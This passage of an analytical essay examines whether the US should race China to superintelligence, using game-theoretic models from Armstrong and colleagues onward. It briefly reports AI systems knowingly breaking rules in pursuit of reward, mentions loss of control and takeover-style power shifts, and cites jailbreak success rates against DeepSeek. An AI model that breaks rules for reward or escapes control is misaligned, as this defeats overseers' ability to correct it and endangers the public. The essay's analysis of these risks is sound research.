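Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and ask how a rival would react. If China believed that the United States was about to gain the power to disarm it, it would have strong reasons to interfere. It could steal the technology, and the race would then give the United States no lasting lead. If theft were impossible, China would have more reason to attack American data centres, perhaps through cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike that it hoped would not provoke nuclear retaliation.

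They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this dilemma. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

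Aschenbrenner himself saw the danger of war, writing that each side would have a big incentive to disable its rival's computing clusters before the rival pulled irreversibly ahead. He proposed that once an American victory was certain, the United States should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer to share the benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. But a country with complete military dominance could break such a promise whenever it liked, and China would know this before accepting.

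Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, and it is hard to imagine either country striking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An attack therefore becomes more likely as leaders come to believe the second premise.

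If winning the race would give a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely, because such an advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. Methods that controlled the previous system might fail on the new one, and researchers would have little time to invent others. Losing control would also be more dangerous, because the system would be able to defeat every army on earth.

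The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is tyranny at home. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States remains a liberal democracy. But superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it, whether they ran a company or part of the security services, as much power over other Americans as over foreigners. A hurried, secret project would also give courts, legislators and the public little time to impose limits.

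Aschenbrenner's own reasoning supports this concern. He hoped that America's constitutional tradition would restrain whoever held such power, but he also thought anyone would find it difficult to resist using it to crush dissent. The third premise is therefore only partly true. The two governments are very different now, but unlimited power might make them more alike.

A country has to avoid all three dangers to enjoy its victory. If it had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of avoiding all three.

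But some of these dangers would remain if the United States stayed out of the race. A Chinese project could also escape control, and it might provoke an American attack. Katzke and Futerman therefore make a better case for a mutual halt than for unilateral restraint.

### The careless rival

If an AI system doesn't obey its owner, no country wins. The usual reply is that the rival would run the same risk or a bigger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued this in a 2026 essay that Bauschard quotes. If China's risk is bigger, the United States has the incentive that Tan calls the saviour premium.

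Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

The evidence shows that some Chinese models are easier to misuse. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a superintelligent system, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist can still pursue goals of its own. American companies haven't solved the problem of control either. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

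The reply also depends on the rival going ahead. Suppose an American project would carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster and a Chinese one 40 per cent, but there is only a one-in-three chance that China would build superintelligence if the United States held back. Restraint then carries a risk of about 13 per cent, which is lower than the 20 per cent risk from the American project, even though the Chinese project would be twice as risky.

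### Does a lead buy time?

Aschenbrenner thought that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, but a two-year lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point. Anthropic similarly warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. This argument may be the most persuasive part of the case for racing, because it appeals to people who fear misalignment more than they fear China.

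Whether a longer lead gives a country more time for safety work depends on how the country gets it. Suppose China will build superintelligence in 48 months and the United States, at its present pace, will do so in 36. The United States would then have 12 months to make its system safe before China catches up. If it sprints and finishes in 24 months, its lead doubles, but the sprint adds no time overall because China still finishes in month 48. The United States would spend 12 of those months working on the finished system instead of on weaker ones.

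That exchange could be a good one, because some alignment problems may appear only in very capable systems, and those systems might also help to solve them. But researchers would have less time with each earlier generation, and the most dangerous system would exist a year sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar calculation, in which doubling the speed of development halves the time available to study AI at each level of ability.

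Slowing China by 12 months would move the deadline to month 60 and give the United States more time without a sprint. The export controls that Anthropic favours could therefore help safety in a way that faster American development could not. If an American sprint prompted China to sprint too, the deadline would move closer.

A government also has to be willing to use its lead for alignment research. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has pursued AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. More time for alignment research would directly address only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their owners want.

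Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ordinary safety rules would use up very little of the American lead. Alexander considered bills in California and New York that would require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the cost of testing at about $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a $25 billion model. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay might bring the total to 1 per cent, and he allowed another 1 per cent for future rules such as independent audits.

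Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. A 2 per cent increase in costs would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 9.8. If every tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the ratio to about two, leaving a lead of only four to seven months.

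He complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also supported those chip sales, which suggests that losing to China isn't their main worry. His estimate depends on informal guesses and on computing power being the main source of the American lead. It also doesn't support a long pause, since stopping for six months would shorten that lead by six months. But it is strong evidence against rejecting basic safety tests on the grounds that China might win.

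### When racing is no longer the dominant choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to show how these objections change the decision. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. They then change one payoff at a time. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

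| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| A decisive advantage is also doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either | Race |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race |

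Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't change either side's best choice, because racing is still better than being the only one to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer dominant in the third row. That is true only of strict dominance, since racing is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. The strategic situation changes fully only in the last row, where a country does best to copy its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

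In the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have been too generous to the case for racing. They reduce the value of winning because a lead might not let the winner dominate, but they leave the value of being left behind at 0. If the winner can't dominate the loser, being left behind is less bad too. Raising that value above 1 would make holding back the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

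In the last row, the decision depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that chance is *q*, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one-third. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, holding back is better when *q* is above about 11 per cent. These thresholds are only illustrations, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely much on anything except the order of their payoffs. In general, a country needs less trust in its rival when a mutual race is much worse than mutual restraint.

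Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does. Racing is the better choice in their tables in that case, but they note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. If so, the value of a mutual race could fall below 0, in which case a country would do better to hold back alone. The answer then depends on enmity. They avoid the question by calling such certainty unrealistic, so the fourth premise is especially important.

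### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what was at stake, but he did not claim that it was already racing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw few signs of a race on either side. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies released their models for anyone to download.

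Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China was still not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies with a commercial interest in it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

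Alexander describes China as a "fast follower". He says, based mainly on personal conversations, that its leaders accept being one or two years behind while they spend a decade building their chip industry. In the meantime, they hope to gain more from AI than the Americans do by putting it into factories, robots and weapons. Leaders who believed that the first superintelligence would be decisive could hardly accept a two-year gap so calmly. Alexander names one important exception, DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng, who takes superintelligence seriously.

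There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic reports that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, that its armed forces are buying commercial AI systems for drones and cyberattacks, and that its strategists hope to use AI to overtake the American military. Chinese companies have started keeping their best models private, which weakens one of the signs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum relied on. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

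Most of this shows that China wants to be a leading AI power, which few people doubt, but not that it is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else or that its government would accept a high risk of disaster to do so. Rendall and colleagues' reading seems to fit the public evidence better, though their evidence could not rule out a secret programme.

China's present restraint is also weak evidence about what it would do if the United States stopped. According to Anthropic, Chinese executives say that a shortage of chips is holding them back, and such a shortage would make China look much the same whether or not its leaders wanted superintelligence. Alexander expects China to be able to compete seriously on computing power by about 2035, and probably to pull ahead after that. He also points out that if a treaty banned both countries from building advanced AI but left China free to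 improve its chips, China would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. An American who wanted a mutual halt could reasonably insist that it cover chips too.

The fourth premise could still become true because Americans act on it. China's leaders can read American calls for dominance, and Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make them think they are running out of time to act. If they responded with a crash programme, American officials would probably take it as proof that China had been racing all along.

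## What do enmity and information do in a model of an AI race?

If each side takes the other's preparations as proof of a race, the danger depends on how they respond to each other. The risk threshold left this out because it applied to a given chance of disaster, which a side could accept or reject. *Racing to the Precipice*, the source of the enmity scale, models competitors who choose how much danger to create. Armstrong and colleagues released it as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Its best-known result is that a race can become more dangerous when the competitors learn more about how capable they are.

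### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which represents things like talent and money. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Each team also chooses its level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

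The winner's level of precautions, *s*, is also its probability of avoiding disaster. If *s* is 0.7, the winner has a 70 per cent chance of building an AI that works and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk. In the model, a team that finishes first and causes a disaster has still won the race.

Suppose two teams, North and South, have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If both take complete precautions, North scores 0.2 and South scores −0.1, so North wins with no risk of disaster. If South alone cuts its precautions to 0.6, its score rises to 0.3 and it wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

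Abandoning all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping a few precautions. If μ is 10, most gaps between teams are too wide for that to work.

The values are the ones used throughout: 1 for a team's own success, 0 for disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success.

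Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach one gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little, sees the others do the same, and cuts them again.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Researchers knew what money and people they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work, so they couldn't tell how much progress they could make with those resources.

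Since the teams all know the same things, they all choose the same precautions, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon). Three quantities decide whether this is worthwhile:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, the chance that its best rival was only just ahead.
- Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *es*.
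- If it wins, which happens with chance 1/*n*, the risk of disaster is higher by ε.

The gain is therefore ε × *es*/μ and the cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium they are equal, which gives

*s* = μ / (*en*).

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take complete precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

With two teams, μ at 1.5 and enmity at 1, each team sets its precautions at 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If one team cut its precautions by 0.03, its chance of winning would rise by two percentage points, which would add 0.015 to its expected payoff. The risk of disaster would also rise by three percentage points in the half of cases where that team wins, which would subtract 0.015. These effects cancel, so neither team gains by changing its precautions.

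At an enmity of 0.5, a place at the front is worth only half as much, and the teams take complete precautions. In this example they do so at any enmity up to 0.75, so moving a quarter of the way from total hostility to indifference removes the danger entirely.

### When each team knows only its own strength

Now suppose that each team learns its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting corners mostly puts its own likely success at risk. A weak team will probably lose, and has less to protect. Precautions therefore rise with capability, and the equilibrium rule is

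*s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams the divisor is 1 + *e*, so at an enmity of 1 each team sets its precautions at half its capability. At an enmity of 0.5 it sets them at two-thirds.

The strongest team always wins under this rule. When two teams draw capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the stronger team's capability averages 1. At an enmity of 1, its average precautions are therefore 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, twice as high as when the teams knew nothing. Even a team with the highest possible capability would take precautions of 0.75, the level every team chose when it knew nothing. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 33 per cent, up from zero in the earlier case.

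So it is harmful for a team to learn how strong it is, even if it learns nothing about the others. Ignorance helps in the model because a team that might be strong or weak has to protect the success it would have if it turned out to be strong.

### When everyone can see the gap

In the third version, every team knows every team's capability. The important quantity is then the capability gap between the top two teams, written Δ (delta). The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

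Take North and South again, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. If North set its precautions at 0.8, South could win by setting its own just below 0.5. That would be worth about 0.5 to South, whereas losing would be worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, so South would overtake. If North sets its precautions at 0.6, South has to go below 0.3 to win. Winning is then worth slightly less than 0.3 and losing is worth exactly 0.3, so South has no reason to try. The general rule for the leader is

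*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, North could take precautions of only 0.3, and a race that it was certain to win would have a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

With two teams and μ at 1.5, the average risk across all possible gaps is about 52 per cent at an enmity of 1 and 30 per cent at 0.5. Public information is therefore slightly more dangerous than private information when the teams are bitter enemies, and slightly safer when they are less hostile.

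*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes two effects of states discovering how far apart they are. States that are far apart compete less, while states that are close cut their precautions sharply. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and 44 per cent of races have a lead that large. At an enmity of 1, the leader needs a lead of 1, which only 11 per cent of races have.

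Emery-Xu and colleagues find historical examples of both effects. President Eisenhower didn't make speed a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States was a close second, launching its own satellite four months later. But Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Better information about a rival's progress could have slowed that race, at least in his case.

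The table below applies the model's formulas to a few more cases.

| Teams | μ | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

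Risk falls as capability matters more, and it falls by a much larger proportion when capabilities are private. With private information, a two-team race is dangerous only if both teams turn out to be weak, since a strong winner is careful, but with public information it is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, however strong they are. At an enmity of 1, doubling the importance of capability (μ) from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8 to 2 per cent with private information and from 23 to 12 per cent with public information.

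Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. The exception is a race with private information in which skill matters a great deal, because having more teams makes a low-skilled winner less likely. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues drew practical advice from these patterns. Funders could favour approaches to AI in which recklessness brings little advantage. Groups could merge, and nations could build trust through joint projects or shared discoveries, since "friendly teams make friendly AIs". They were less hopeful about controlling what teams know.

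### Teams that would prefer a disaster

The paper considers enmity only up to 1. Above 1, a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. Some people say they feel this way about real rivals, so the calculation is worth extending to them. Suppose enmity is 2, so that a rival's safe win is worth −1, with two teams and μ at 1.5 as before.

Two of the three formulas still apply. Teams that know nothing set their precautions at 0.375, which gives a risk of 62.5 per cent. Teams that know only their own capability set their precautions at a third of it, which gives a risk of about 67 per cent.

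The formula for public information wrongly gives 75 per cent here, because it allows negative precautions. In a race where the higher score always wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the second team's precautions as (1 − *e*) times the leader's, which is negative when enmity, *e*, is above 1. For North and South, the formula gives precautions of 0.15 and −0.15, but a team can't go below zero. The most South can threaten is to take no precautions, which would give it a score of 0.9. North can match that score with precautions of 0.3, and is sure to win if it goes slightly below 0.3.

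South would already make this threat at an enmity of 1, so higher enmity doesn't force North any lower, and the risk with public information stays at about 52 per cent. With these numbers, public information becomes safer than private information at an enmity of about 1.1 and safer than ignorance at about 1.6, so it is the safest of the three conditions at an enmity of 2.

I would not take much comfort from this result.

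The result depends on the assumption that the losing team cannot interfere. If North takes precautions of 0.3, South has a 30 per cent chance of living under a North victory, which it values at −1, so it would prefer North's project to fail. A real government in South's position might sabotage North's safety work or steal its technology, but South can do neither in the model.

At an enmity of 2, two evenly matched teams value the race at 0, the same as certain disaster, because the rival's success is as likely as a team's own and as bad for that team as its own success is good. Above 2, both teams would be worse off by their own standards if they both promised to take complete precautions. At an enmity of 3, for example, the promise would be worth −0.5 to each.

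### Agreeing about the danger

By assumption, all the teams in this model agree about the technical danger and are right about it. Each team knows that precautions of 0.75 mean a 25 per cent chance of disaster, and knows that its rivals know this too. They still race and cut their precautions.

For enmities up to 1, the most capable team wins in all three versions, as it would if every team took complete precautions. With no information and an enmity of 1, each team values the race at 0.375 but would value a fully careful contest at 0.5. They run the extra risk only because neither can rely on the other to be careful.

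*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Armstrong and colleagues call their result a special case of this. But the harmful information in their model is about the teams' capabilities, and information about danger can have the opposite effect.

Suppose that, in a slightly modified version of the model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information about capability both think cutting corners is only four-fifths as dangerous as it really is. They then set their precautions at 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the true risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Telling them the true danger would reduce the risk to 25 per cent. The remaining risk comes from their rivalry, so further research on the danger would not remove it.

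Bostrom similarly distinguished between kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, provided it didn't reveal too much else, and that developers should share information about potential risks. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify a race. Publishing algorithms and source code could bring competitors closer together, leaving the leader unable to pause for, say, six months of safety work without losing its lead.

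The distinction is harder to keep in practice. When a test shows that an AI system can break into secure computers, people learn of a danger, but rivals also learn how capable the system is.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model's result could be an information hazard, because teams that heard ignorance was safer might become secretive and find it harder to trust one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder agreements.

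### What the model leaves out

In the model, the teams choose their precautions at the same time and can't revise them. A real laboratory might become more careful as it saw a dangerous system taking shape. It might also announce its policy first, which can change the outcome. Suppose North, with its lead of 0.3, irrevocably commits to complete precautions, and South has an enmity of 1. South can then win with precautions just under 0.7, so the risk of disaster falls from 70 per cent to about 30. North loses the race but prefers this outcome if its own enmity is below about 0.57.

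Enmity is also the same for every team in the model. If it differed, the leader's precautions in the public version would depend on the second team's enmity, which determines when that team would overtake. A leader that didn't mind losing could still cut corners because its rival minded losing.

The model has no bargaining either. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a Windfall Clause, under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose two companies, each with an enmity of 1, pledge half the prize to causes they value 60% as much as keeping the money. The winner then gets 0.8 and the loser 0.3, instead of 1 and 0. Effective enmity drops to 0.625, which is below the limit of 0.75 for complete precautions when nobody knows who is ahead. Each company's expected value rises from 0.375 to 0.55.

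Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a clause when the competition is most dangerous. They propose that it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gives up money while others hold out. Enforcement could fail because a company that had won might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The problem is probably worse between states, because a government that fears subjection wants a guarantee about the winner's power, which is harder to divide than profits.

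In the model, disaster is worth 0 to every team. Bova and colleagues note that this assumes it hurts them all equally. Teams would have more reason to be careful if an accident mainly hurt the team responsible, and less if it mainly hurt outsiders.

Finally, the highest score always wins in the model, so even a tiny cut in precautions can decide a close race. Luck weakens the incentive to make such cuts, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck matters enough, public information becomes safer than private information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another recent model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a safe pace.

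## Do later models overturn these results?

Later researchers have kept much of the 2013 model and changed a few assumptions at a time. Most of their work confirms that enmity makes a race more dangerous, but the effect of information depends on what rivals learn: who is ahead, how dangerous the technology is, or how much the other side hates losing.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

In the original model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with one in which a higher score only improves the odds. A state's chance of winning is

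1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where "exp" is the exponential function and the lead is the state's score minus its rival's. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At 0, the race is a coin toss. At 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and at 50 it wins 99 per cent of the time. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

Suppose two states know that they are exactly level. If one trims its precautions by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *mes*ε/4. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

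*s* = 2 / (*me*),

up to a maximum of 1. With *m* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, both states set their precautions at 0.67 and the risk of disaster is 33 per cent. Without luck, level rivals would drop all their precautions and disaster would be certain.

Luck also lowers the risk of disaster when one side is ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, North ran a 40 per cent risk of disaster in the original model. If *m* is 6, North's equilibrium precautions rise from 0.6 to about 0.85, and South's are about 0.67. North now wins only two-thirds of the time, but the risk of disaster falls to about 21 per cent.

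Luck affects the 2013 finding that public information can be more dangerous than private information. With public information and no luck, the top two scores are almost level, so even a little luck makes a further cut in precautions much less valuable. When capabilities are private, the stronger state usually wins by a clear margin, so a little luck changes few results and weak states keep cutting precautions. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous when *m* is lower.

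Their answer differs from the 2013 result because they allow for luck, but the older result remains correct for highly decisive races. Part of the older result also holds at any level of luck, namely that states are never safer when they know only their own strength than when they know nothing. In the same example, the risk when states know nothing is 20 per cent without luck and about 5 per cent when *m* is 6.

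The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

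A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to build, and they prioritised speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness about capabilities early in a technology's development and privacy near the end. The experts they cited in 2023 thought human-level AI was decades away. If it is now close and requires little more than scaling up existing systems, their case for openness is weaker.

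They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 1, μ is 1.5, and nobody knows who is ahead. If luck plays no part, equilibrium precautions fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent. This is because each state now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions when it wins, and it doesn't mind a disaster when it loses.

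### When rivals spend safety gains on speed

Research that makes a technology safer can also tempt rivals to use it sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The first state to deploy successfully wins.

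In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait. If the state behind then catches up, both deploy the weaker version. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys the weaker version at once, and both states would deploy the most powerful one if the other caught up. Below 17 per cent, each state immediately deploys the most powerful version it has. A research programme that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall, because the states would stop waiting. Cutting it from 16 to 5 per cent would help, because the states would already be deploying their most powerful versions immediately.

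The less hostile the rivals are, the more likely safety research is to backfire. Bitter enemies may already be using their most dangerous technology, so making it safer reduces the risk. Friendlier rivals show more restraint, which they may relax if the technology becomes safer. This is a possible exception to Bostrom's view that sharing safety techniques is unambiguously good. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial improvement until they have made the technology much safer.

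Their model also gives a different answer about close races. A state that is slightly behind may deploy a technology it barely understands, because waiting would probably mean defeat. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. A tie can therefore be safer than a gap when enmity is high and the trailing state is still capable, but the gap is safer when enmity is moderate or the trailing state has little chance of winning even if it is reckless.

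### Whether agreeing about the danger helps

Two models from 2025 lead to opposite conclusions about a shared estimate of the risk. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. Finishing first is worth *A*, finishing second is worth *B*, and acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of finishing first is *x*, which is less than one-half.

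Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and *x* is one-quarter. The gain is then 2. If the countries agree that the expected loss from the danger of acceleration is less than 2, each accelerates whatever the other does. If they agree that it is more than 2, mutual restraint is stable because neither gains by breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both face that loss anyway and the other might as well compete. Agreement about the danger makes restraint possible, but each country still has to trust the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

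They do the same harm whoever would have won. On the enmity scale, a disaster harms an actor less if it prevents a rival's victory. If *x* is still one-quarter and careful development carries no risk, the outcome is worth 1 − 0.5*e* to each side when both are careful. Accelerating alone is worth (1 − *r*)(1 − 0.25*e*), where *r* is the risk that acceleration creates.

| Enmity (*e*) | Agreed risk above which mutual restraint is stable |
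|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | None short of certain disaster |

Two governments that agreed that the risk was 40 per cent could keep to a pact if their enmity were 1, but not if it were 1.5.

Tan starts with the race already under way and finds no such stable restraint. In his model, a bigger shared disaster only widens what he calls the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the technology. This doesn't require high enmity, because each side expects its rival to deploy anyway and create the same risk.

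An actor has an extra reason to race when it thinks its rival is more careless, and this "saviour premium" can determine whether it races at all. Suppose deployment costs 10, a disaster costs 100, and an actor thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of deploying safely. If it thinks its rival would be just as safe, it deploys first only if the prize is worth at least 12.5. If it gives the rival only a 70 per cent chance, it deploys first even for a prize worth nothing. If each side thinks the other is more careless, evidence that the two projects are equally safe would slow them down, even if it didn't change their view of how bad a disaster would be.

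The option to sabotage a rival can make cooperation harder still. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that cooperation brings the most economic growth, but that in a single round each country's dominant choice is to sabotage the other.

### When the prize is far away

In a second version of the RAND model, countries develop AI over many rounds and earn something from each one. With the same numbers and a shared cost of 1, accelerating would be the better choice in a single round. Over many rounds, if artificial general intelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 1 more. Restraint is therefore easier when artificial general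 intelligence is likely to be further off, provided that careful development does earn more in the meantime.

Evolutionary game theory gives a similar result without assuming that anyone plans ahead. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Careless developers work faster by a factor *s*, but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. In a short race for a big prize, two numbers divide the possible risks into three ranges:

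- Below 1 − 1/*s*, developers are better off if everyone is careless, and carelessness spreads.
- Between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), they would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness still spreads.
- Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), careful conduct spreads.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the middle range of risk runs from 33 to 78 per cent. This range exists because a careless developer can take the whole prize from a careful one. Regulation would help in this range, and adding competitors widens it. In a very long race, income from each step matters more than the final prize, and careful conduct spreads at much lower risks.

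Han and colleagues even recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races, because excessive caution slows useful innovation. That advice makes sense for ordinary products but wouldn't apply to a technology that could kill people outside the race, since the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. The model also has no separate measure of enmity, because its developers care about what they earn, not who beats them.

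The structure of the competition also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same developers into networks where a few have many more connections than the rest, and found much less careless conduct. Regulators might then influence a whole industry through a few central companies, though this helps less in a contest between two states.

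### Sharing the prize after the leader is known

The earlier example of a Windfall Clause, under which competitors promise to give away part of an enormous profit, assumed that nobody knew who was ahead. Bova and colleagues find that even a known leader often has good reason to sign one, because its lead doesn't protect it from a disaster.

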